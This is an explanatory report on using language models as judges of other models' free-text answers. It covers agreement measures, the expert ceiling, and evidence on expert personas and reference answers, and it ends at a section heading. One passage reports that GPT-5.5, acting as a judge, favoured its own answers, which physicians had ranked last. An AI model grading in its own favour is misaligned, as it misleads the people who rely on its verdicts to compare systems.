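# Expert-Written Rubrics and Reference Answers for Bringing Model Judges Closer to Experts

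## What does a model judge do, and how is its distance from experts measured?

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. Developers use them because much of what models now produce is free text, such as a discharge summary, a legal memo or advice to a patient, and no answer key can list every acceptable version. Experts (here, people with professional training in the task's field) can grade free text, but their time is expensive. The practice of using model judges has spread fast. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used a model judge on healthcare tasks, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from January and February 2026.

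On specialised tasks, a model judge's verdicts can differ from those of doctors, lawyers and other experts. To reduce the difference, developers have tried telling the judge to act as an expert, showing it a reference answer, giving it criteria that experts wrote, and training it on expert verdicts. Comparing these four methods requires knowing where each one enters the grading process and having a way to measure how far the judge was from the experts to begin with.

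### The judge's input and output

A model judge works from a prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for documenting model judges, lists the parts the prompt can have: a role, instructions, evaluation criteria and their definitions, references, the input to grade and the form of the output. Only the instructions, the input and some form of output are hard to leave out.

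When the judge scores one answer, it receives the question and the answer and returns a grade, which may be a number on a scale or a yes or no on one narrow point. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 in both ways to grade the answers of medical models. For safety, GPT-4 received a patient's question and the answer, and returned a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 with a short justification. For quality, it received the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returned "true" (met) or "false" (not met) with a brief reason. The second format needs a separate call to the judge for every criterion, which means 10 to 20 calls per conversation on one medical benchmark, according to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*.

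In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and returns the better answer. The result doesn't show how good either answer is, so even when both are dangerous, one is still chosen as better. The judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. A common precaution, described by Li and colleagues, is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

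### Where each remedy enters

A persona prompt changes the line that tells the judge what role to take. For example, the prompt for Shi and colleagues' safety judge begins, "You are an expert evaluator of medical-assistant responses". This line adds no facts about the task and no standard for grading it. If it brings the judge closer to experts, it must do so by getting the model to use something it had already learned.

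A reference answer adds information by giving the judge a model solution to compare with the answer it is grading. The task then shifts from assessing whether the answer is good towards checking whether it agrees with the reference. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, sorts the methods by what anchors the grade: nothing, a reference answer, general criteria, criteria written for the task, or another answer.

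A rubric breaks the overall question into a list of criteria, often with points attached. *Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian user chats, gives the usual argument that a single overall score forces the judge to combine many dimensions at once, whereas a verdict on one criterion is narrower and easier to get right. With a rubric, simple arithmetic combines the verdicts instead of the model, weighting each by the points that the rubric's writer assigned.

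Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can leave the prompt as it was. Developers train the judge further on answers that experts have graded, until it grades as the experts did. The grading standard is then stored in the model's weights, where people can't read it as they could a rubric. Li and colleagues counted fine-tuning in only 10 of their 134 studies, compared with 132 for prompt engineering. Another five used distillation, in which a small judge learns from the verdicts of a larger model. Distillation can make a judge cheaper to run, but the small judge learns any expert knowledge indirectly, through the larger model.

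### From criteria to a score

Suppose a rubric assigns $w_j$ points to criterion $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. The usual score, in the form that Shi and colleagues give it, is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

or, in words, the points of the criteria met, divided by the maximum positive points.

For example, a rubric might have three criteria worth +7, +5 and −6. If the judge marks only the first and third as met, the score is (7 + 0 − 6) / (7 + 5) = 1/12, or about 0.08.

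The negative criterion describes a fault, such as "recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease", so "met" means the fault is present. Meeting it subtracts points from the numerator but doesn't change the denominator. An answer that avoids the fault therefore gains nothing, and in this case would keep its score of 7/12, or about 0.58. An answer that has the fault and meets no positive criteria would score −6/12. Shi and colleagues allow negative scores for single conversations and clip only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1.

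A judge must keep track of each criterion's sign, so Shi and colleagues' prompt specifies that "true" on a negative criterion means the undesirable behaviour is present. The effect of a wrong verdict also depends on the criterion's weight. An error on the −6 criterion changes the score by half of the maximum, and an error on the +5 criterion changes it by about 0.42 of the maximum. Many rubric judges weight every criterion equally. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that this lets an uncertain verdict on tone count as much as a near-certain verdict on length.

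### Four measures of agreement

Researchers test a model judge by having it and experts grade the same answers, then comparing their verdicts. This is a meta-evaluation, a test of the judge rather than of the models it grades. The result depends heavily on which measure of agreement the researchers use.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. It is easy to understand but misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians in HealthBench marked 77.0% of criteria as met. A judge that always returns "met" would therefore agree with them 77% of the time.

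Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_e$ comes from how often each grader uses each verdict. The always-"met" judge uses "met" 100% of the time and the experts use it 77% of the time, so $P_e$ = 1 × 0.77 + 0 × 0.23 = 0.77. That equals $P_o$, and kappa is 0.

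Macro F1 treats the two verdicts as two separate jobs. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of correct uses, divided by that same number plus all the errors:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the cases where the judge and the experts both gave the verdict, $FP$ the cases where only the judge gave it, and $FN$ the cases where only the experts did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Over 100 criteria, the always-"met" judge has an F1 of 154/177, or about 0.87, on "met" and 0 on "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

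A hypothetical judge that does read the answers might get 62 of the 77 criteria that the experts marked as met right, and 15 of the 23 others. It would also agree with the experts on 77 of 100.

| | Always "met" | Judge that reads |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 77% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.73 |

This is not just a classroom case. When Shi and colleagues had clinicians check GPT-4's safety labels, three of their twelve groups of 40 answers showed the same agreement of 82.5%, with kappas of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.62. Something close to the always-"met" judge also turns up in practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports model judges on HelpSteer2, a set of answers with ratings on several attributes, that did worse than a constant guess naming each attribute's most frequent level. (The guess had a small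 advantage, since its levels came from the same data.)

Kappa and macro F1 both change with the mix of verdicts, even when the judge stays the same. If the experts had marked 95% of criteria as met, and the reading judge from the table had kept the same error rates on each verdict, its kappa would fall from 0.41 to 0.18. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses this as the "kappa paradox". Kappas from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

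In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) propose the measure in the last row of the table, which averages the share of "met" cases the judge gets right and the share of "not met" cases it gets right. It does not depend on how common each kind of case is. They show that the choice of measure can change which judge is selected. In a test set where 8.3% of answers broke a safety rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other answers, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scored higher on macro F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). They assume that the judge is used to compare how often different models misbehave, and that the labels are correct. The second assumption is harder to defend where experts disagree. Most studies of expert agreement still report kappa or macro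 F1.

Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem. If the order of answers is randomised, a judge that always picks A scores about 50%, so plain accuracy is informative.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use a rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's. It measures whether the judge puts the answers in the same order as the experts, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. It ignores how high or low the scores are. If an expert gives three essays 40, 55 and 70 points and the judge gives them 60, 75 and 90, the rank correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 60 the expert passes one essay and the judge passes all three. A uniform gap like this is harmless when ranking models but serious when deciding whether any of them is safe enough to use.

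### The expert ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so perfect agreement with them would be the wrong target for a model judge. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, even though every corrector had the model solution.

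The expert ceiling is how much experts agree with one another on the same items, by the same measure. It is the realistic target for a judge. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), for example, a judge of machine-written literature surveys reached an average kappa of 0.646 with human experts, close to the 0.696 that the experts reached with each other.

The word "ceiling" is a little misleading, since a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three domain experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations, while a model pipeline agreed with them on 95.7%. Suppose every criterion has a right verdict, and each expert independently misses it 10% of the time. Two experts then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a judge that is always right agrees with each expert 90% of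 the time. Real experts make some of the same mistakes, so the effect will usually be smaller, but agreement above the ceiling doesn't necessarily mean that the study is wrong or that the judge is superhuman. James, citing earlier work, also warns against treating human agreement as a hard limit on performance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The judges that passed ranged from 0.781 to 0.816.

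When human readers rarely agree beyond chance, there is hardly a standard to compare a judge with. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.17 between human readers in an astronomy pilot. Two frontier models in the same pilot agreed with each other at 0.60, which suggests that agreement among models should not be used as a substitute for agreement with experts.

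### The share of the gap recovered

With a starting point and a ceiling, one can express a remedy's benefit as a fraction:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{agreement with the remedy} - \text{agreement without it}}{\text{expert ceiling} - \text{agreement without it}}$$

Suppose a judge agrees with experts at a kappa of 0.40 without a rubric and 0.55 with one, and the experts agree with each other at 0.70. The rubric has recovered 0.15 of the 0.30 gap, or half. This fraction has the same form as the "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to study strong models trained on labels from weaker ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates that formula.

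The share is useful because it puts a medical study that reports kappa and a legal study that reports correlation on one scale. It has three limits, which determine which results can be used.

Measuring what a rubric contributes requires running the same judge with and without it, on the same answers and against the same experts. If a study reports a kappa of 0.75 for a judge with a rubric but never ran that judge without one, readers can't tell how much of the agreement is due to the rubric.

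The share is also unstable when the gap is small. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy changed the share by 12 points. Variants of the method scored between 12.0% and 21.8%, and their shares ranged from 7% to 127%. In the *DeepSurvey* case, the judge started only 0.05 below the experts, so a further gain of 0.02 in kappa would count as 40% of the gap even though it could well be noise. In such cases, the raw numbers are less misleading than the share.

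The third limit is that measured agreement depends on whether the judge is compared with single experts or with the majority of a panel. A majority is a steadier target because individual errors cancel out. In the toy calculation above, the judge that is always right agrees with a single expert 90% of the time and with the majority of three experts 97% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect on real annotations. With the texts and model outputs held fixed, replacing three individual coders with their majority vote raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several graders. If a study started with a gap of 0.30 and made this change halfway through, the change would look like a remedy that closed over a quarter of the gap.

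The choice of target can also move the result the other way. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. The ceiling also depends on the target. Nagl reports that when 17 US law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Nagl treats the two as different standards. A judge compared with a panel therefore needs a ceiling that comes from comparing a held-out expert with a panel, because mixing the two kinds of target inflates the share.

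### Three kinds of error

Low agreement shows that the judge and the experts differ, but not where. The difference could arise in at least three places.

A judge can be wrong about which criteria matter. When judging a letter to a patient, for example, it may reward completeness, while a physician first looks for the warning to stop a drug. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolates this error by having the same judge compare the same pairs of answers three times: with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with a rubric that human annotators wrote. Because the judge is the same, any difference between the second and third runs comes from the choice of criteria.

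A model judge can also be wrong about whether a criterion is met, even when it has the right criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases of both wrong passes and wrong failures. One judge passed a table row because it included the market, the study period and the main conclusion, although it lacked other fields that the criterion required. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right filters for a code search because the answer never explicitly called them a necessary safeguard, which the criterion did not require.

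The last kind of error comes from adding up the points. The answer that scored 1/12 ranks above one that says nothing useful and does nothing wrong, which scores 0. If the fault worth −6 is a dangerous dose, most physicians would presumably prefer the useless answer. The order would then be wrong even though every verdict was correct, because the points don't capture how the expert weighs merits against faults. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that redundant criteria also distort the total, since an answer collects points twice for one merit. This error doesn't require a model judge. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys did the grading, and their rubric scores recovered the intended order of quality far less well than their own pairwise comparisons did.

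The remedies address different errors. An expert-written rubric supplies the criteria and, if it assigns points, a rule for adding them up, but the judge must still apply each criterion. A reference answer only implies the criteria, so the judge must work out which parts of the answer are essential. Training the judge on expert verdicts could in principle correct all three errors at once, though it is hard to tell from the outside which ones it corrected.

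The measures also differ in which of these errors they reflect. Kappa or macro F1 on single criteria reflects only the second error, because the criteria are given and no scores are combined. Agreement with an expert's overall preference or ranking reflects all three errors without separating them. A judge can therefore score well in one kind of meta-evaluation and poorly in the other, and both results can be correct.

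## How large is the gap without help, and does telling the judge to act as an expert close it?

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On general chat, GPT-4 and human readers agreed on the better answer 85% of the time (Zheng et al., 2023, cited in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026). In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between model judges and experts of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as documentation, and 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. On the harder tasks, physicians reached a macro F1 of only 0.57 to 0.73 with each other, so the judges were already close to the level of agreement between experts despite their lower scores.

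In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) collected the figures needed to calculate what share of the gap a persona prompt closes.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

The researchers wrote 25 questions in dietetics, on topics such as managing a disease or a food allergy, and 25 in mental health, on topics such as anxiety and bipolar disorder. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every question. Ten registered dietitians, with an average of 9.6 years of experience, and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 15.2, then compared the two answers to each question in their field. They chose the better answer overall and on two narrower criteria, such as accuracy, and briefly explained each choice. GPT-4 made the same comparisons, with the answers in random order.

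On the overall choice, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so GPT-4 was 14 points above chance in dietetics, compared with 25 for the experts, and 10 points above chance in mental health, compared with 22.

The written explanations suggest what the judge missed. One dietitian rejected an answer because it did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it named a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these and repeated details from the answers instead. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts wanted answers a client could take in.

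Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had learned the preferences of ordinary users, since developers mostly train models on feedback from non-experts. So they recruited ten lay people per field to judge the same answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p < 0.0001 suggests. If each question counts once, 20 matches out of 25 against 16 out of 25 gives a p-value of about 0.21. Getting a much smaller value requires counting each person's judgments separately, even though everyone judged the same 25 pairs.

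### What four points amount to

For the persona condition, Szymanski and colleagues added a line to the judge's instructions, such as "You are also a clinical psychologist". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including a request to pick the best output "from a human perspective", which is not obviously a request for an expert's view. Agreement rose to 68% in dietetics and 64% in mental health. (These are the figures in the paper's abstract, so readers who see only the abstract may take them for the plain judge's.)

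Telling the judge to act as an expert recovers 4/11 (36%) of the gap in dietetics and 4/12 (33%) in mental health, which would be a very good result for one added sentence.

But with 25 questions per field, four points is one question. The judge went from 16 matches to 17 in dietetics and from 15 to 16 in mental health. If the persona only changed one verdict per field at random, both changes would bring the judge into agreement with the experts one time in four. Detecting a real gain of four points would take hundreds of questions.

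The starting gap is also uncertain. With 25 questions, a measured rate of 64% is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 80%, and a measured rate of 60% with a true rate of about 41% to 77%. Both ranges include the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

With the persona, GPT-4's agreement with lay people fell from 80% to 76% in both fields. This may not be independent evidence that the judge moved towards experts, because when it changes its verdict on a question where the two groups disagree, it gains a match with one group and loses a match with the other. Two changed verdicts, one in each field, could therefore produce both the rise in agreement with experts and the fall in agreement with lay people.

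Szymanski and colleagues don't explain how they combined ten experts' choices when comparing them with the judge. They may have pooled the votes, since every overall agreement rate is a multiple of 4%, which is what a single pooled verdict per question would produce. If so, the 75% ceiling for dietetics is probably too low, because it measures agreement between pairs of experts. For example, if each dietitian independently sided with the group 85% of the time, any two would agree about 75% of the time, as these did. Against a ceiling of 85%, the persona closes 19% of the gap in dietetics rather than 36%.

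### Gains on some questions, losses on others

The narrower questions fall into five groups. The table gives the judge's agreement with experts on each, without and with the persona.

| | Dietetics, plain | Dietetics, persona | Mental health, plain | Mental health, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
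| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Each field had 50 of these questions, or about ten per group, so most of the changes again amount to one question. The rise in agreement on accuracy in dietetics is consistent with a move from five matches out of nine to six. The largest change, the fall in agreement on clarity in mental health, is about three questions out of ten. The small gain on the overall choice did not extend to these more detailed questions. Averaged over the five groups, agreement fell slightly in both fields, from 60.4% to 59.2% in dietetics and from 68.2% to 66.0% in mental health.

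If the fall in clarity is real, the expert persona may explain it. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the persona made the judge favour technical, detailed answers. The psychologists, however, worried that too much information could confuse or alarm a client, and one mentioned a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 may have preferred answers that sound like an expert's writing over answers an expert would want a client to read.

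### Why a persona can change priorities without adding knowledge

A persona prompt adds no facts, so it can only change how the judge uses the information it already has. Telling the judge "you are a clinical psychologist" shifts it towards the vocabulary, tone and concerns that it learned to associate with psychologists, so it may give more weight to a danger it would otherwise overlook.

Research on personas for models that answer questions fits this account. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas on six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to act as a mathematician.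 Personas did improve tone, format and caution. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, and expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories of open-ended tasks.

Hu and colleagues propose a possible explanation that they didn't test directly, that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They also note that their science persona added no facts and only made the format more structured, which the model judge scoring the answers preferred. Some of the measured gains may therefore reflect that preference.

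But in two models trained to reason step by step before answering, every persona, relevant or not, improved scores on reasoning, coding and science. A matching expert persona helped no more than a random one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra text in the prompt rather than to expertise. Many recent judges also reason before they answer, so tests of expert personas on them should include an irrelevant persona as a control.

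A medical experiment shows more directly how a persona can raise accuracy without adding knowledge. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five clinical models to choose between home care, routine care and emergency care for each patient. Telling the models to be an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases, which came from 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases. The personas also made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. A model that chooses emergency care more often will be more accurate where most patients need it and less accurate where most don't, even if its medical knowledge is the same.

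By analogy, telling a judge to be a psychologist may make it stricter or more likely to reward technical detail. Its agreement with experts would then rise or fall depending on whether it was previously too lenient or gave technical detail too little weight. Both studies gave the persona to the model answering the question, so they are only indirect evidence about judges, and neither tested whether a persona brings a 2026 judge closer to experts.

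### How far newer judges are from experts

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and better models might have closed the gap without help. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four later judges with experts: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 1,000 mental health conversations with ten responses each, one from the original human-derived data and nine from models. Three experts with psychiatric training and all four judges scored the responses from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, for a total of 70,000 ratings per judge. The judges' prompt defined each score but contained no persona.

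The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The version in the table is not affected by uniform differences in leniency, which the next column shows. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest average expert scores among the nine answering models.

| | Consistency with experts, four judges | Judge's average minus experts' | Spread between models |
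|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 1.44 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 1.44 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 1.52 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.98 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.81 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.50 |

Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety and relevance may require expertise that the judges lack. Another possible explanation, based on the last column, is that the experts gave all nine models high safety scores, between 4.46 and 4.96, which left very little difference for a judge to detect. Consistency was lowest on the three attributes where the models' scores were closest together. Both explanations could be true, and these data can't separate them.

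The high values also need care because Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating the correlation. A value of 0.92 therefore means that the judge ranks *models* much as the experts do. Scoring single answers is much harder. On informativeness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a consistency of 0.92, yet its typical error on one answer (the root mean square) was 0.91 points. Giving every answer the experts' average score would have produced an error of 1.05. On relevance, the judge's error was 1.00, worse than the 0.85 that this constant guess would have produced, though the guess has the advantage of being based on the experts' actual average.

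The study does not report how closely its three experts agreed with each other, and without that ceiling we cannot calculate how much of the gap between the judge and the experts remains.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on real questions from physicians. 149 US physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to questions in their own specialties. Physicians who compared the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

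The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but not on the order of the rest. The average rank correlation with the physicians' order was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Assuming no ties, the judges ordered a pair of systems as the physicians did about 73%, 63% and 40% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.5 did worst largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. With only four systems to rank, swapping one pair changes a correlation by 0.33, so the exact values could easily shift. OpenEvidence, whose tool the physicians rated best, also supplied the questions and sent out the survey. Its lead on accuracy was smaller among physicians who didn't have an account with it.

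Combining the judges didn't help; the panel's average correlation was −0.07. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result by Williams and colleagues, in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria and combining judges helped little. Averaging removes errors that differ between judges but not errors they share.

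## How much does a reference answer help?

If a judge grades badly because it doesn't know the right answer, the obvious remedy is to give it one.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a company that leases telephones for its sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on 31 March in each of the next two years, and the task is to work out how the lease affects its 2023 accounts. To grade an answer unaided, a judge must know that accounting rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value items, spread the $21,000 total over two years, calculate the nine months' share for 2023 as $7,875, and see that $4,875 remains to be recorded after the first payment. With a reference answer, the judge can look for those last two figures.

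A judge's lack of knowledge matters less when it only has to compare an answer with a reference. It still needs some understanding, because a correct answer may use different words from the reference and a wrong one may use nearly the same words. Krumdick and colleagues tested similarity alone by choosing whichever of two answers was more similar to the reference. The best of six automatic similarity measures reached a kappa of 0.38 with human graders, while model judges using the same references reached 0.50 to 0.87.

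Exam markers have long worked from prepared solutions. SciEx, a 2024 benchmark of university exams, similarly gave model judges reference answers, along with examples of graded work.

### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues worked with experts in business and finance to write 160 questions with worked solutions. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. Six models answered all 200, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers discarded the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, then had five of the six models judge the rest. Each judge graded the answers with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with a human-written one.

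The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it didn't. The table shows each judge's kappa with the analysts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Couldn't answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
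| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was much worse at grading answers to questions it had itself got wrong. A human-written reference almost removed the difference. An overall agreement rate can hide this problem because it mostly reflects the more common kind of question. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so its overall agreement rate is relatively weak evidence of how well it grades the hardest ones, where developers would most like a reliable judge.

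The pattern was similar when the judges graded single answers instead of pairs. The human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.21 to 0.67 on the questions the model couldn't answer, and from 0.46 to 0.59 on those it could. Without a reference, its kappa over all answers was 0.48, higher than on either group of questions. This can happen because kappa depends on the mix of verdicts, and the other models presumably failed more often on the questions that GPT-4o failed. It is therefore safer to compare results on the same questions.

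If we assume that the expert ceiling is perfect agreement (a kappa of 1), the human-written references closed 38% to 62% of the gap over all questions in single grading, depending on the judge, and 40% to 79% in the pairwise comparison. Any real ceiling would be lower, which would make these shares larger. They are already well above what the evidence on persona prompts supports.

But the analysts also graded with the same reference solutions. Some of the gain may therefore come from the shared answer key rather than from the judge moving closer to what an expert would have concluded independently. If a reference contained a mistake, the judge and the analysts could both follow it, and the result would count as agreement. This probably matters little for a calculation with one right answer, but it could matter a lot in medicine or law.

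A good reference can sometimes make up for a weaker judge. The abstract of *No Free Labels* says that a weak judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B, with good references, agrees with humans better than GPT-4o does with model-written ones. This is true in single grading (0.63 against 0.52), but in pairwise comparison GPT-4o with its own references agreed with humans better (0.64 against 0.56).

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

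A developer can paste a reference into the prompt with or without explaining how the judge should use it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets, which cover instruction following, general chat and summarisation. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair. The judges were 11 open models weaker than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o wrote the references. The table shows how often the judges chose the same answer as the people.

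| Prompt | What the judge receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | A plain request to choose the better answer | 72.3% |
| Self-Ref | The same, with a reference the judge wrote | 73.3% |
| LLMBar-Ref | The same, with GPT-4o's reference | 74.0% |
| Ref-Free | Detailed criteria, no reference | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's reference and an instruction to choose the more similar answer | 77.7% |
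| RefEval | The detailed criteria, GPT-4o's reference and instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Merely including GPT-4o's reference answer raised accuracy by 1.7 points. RefEval added instructions to treat the reference as correct and effective, check the facts in each answer against it, and consider how closely each answer matched it.

Shi, Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 6.8 points, the difference between RefEval and the plainest prompt. But RefEval also has better general criteria than that prompt. Ref-Free, which has nearly the same wording as RefEval but no reference, scored 1.4 points above the plainest prompt. The reference and the instructions for using it therefore account for the other 5.4 points.

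The instructions matter because a judge given a reference answer and a list of criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, may still grade from its own impression of the text. Telling it to check each fact against the reference makes the comparison part of the task. But if it is told only to find the answer more similar to the reference, it may overlook what the original instruction asked for. This would explain why RefMatch did slightly worse than RefEval, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

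Weaker judges usually gained more from a reference answer. Mistral Nemo's accuracy rose from 63.7% with Ref-Free to 73.2% with RefEval, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse with the reference, falling from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o gained less than a point when it judged with references it had written itself. These results fit the finding in *No Free Labels* that a reference helps most when it contains information the judge lacks.

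Shi, Liu and colleagues also report how often human annotators agreed with each other on four of the datasets. We can use these rates to calculate what share of the gap between Ref-Free and human agreement the reference closed.

| Dataset | Without reference | With reference | Human agreement | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.4% | 86.8% | 90% | 52% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 67.8% | 74.9% | 95% | 26% |
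| MT-Bench | 70.9% | 76.7% | 81% | 57% |
| InstruSum | 71.0% | 74.5% | 100% | 12% |

The InstruSum share is artificially low because Shi, Liu and colleagues kept only the summaries on which all annotators agreed, which made the ceiling 100%. The other shares depend on the starting prompt. On MT-Bench, the detailed criteria without a reference did worse than the plain prompt, which scored 74.6%. Measuring from the plain prompt instead would reduce the share from 57% to 33%. On LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer of each pair has a tempting tone or format, the same change would increase the share from 26% to 40%.

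These are also gaps between judges and people on fairly general tasks, most of which would not necessarily give a doctor or lawyer an advantage over another careful reader. Shi, Liu and colleagues recommend testing references in specialised fields. A judge that is strong at general chat may lack the relevant knowledge in those fields and behave more like the weak judges in this experiment. A reference could then help more, but only if it is correct.

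### Who writes the reference

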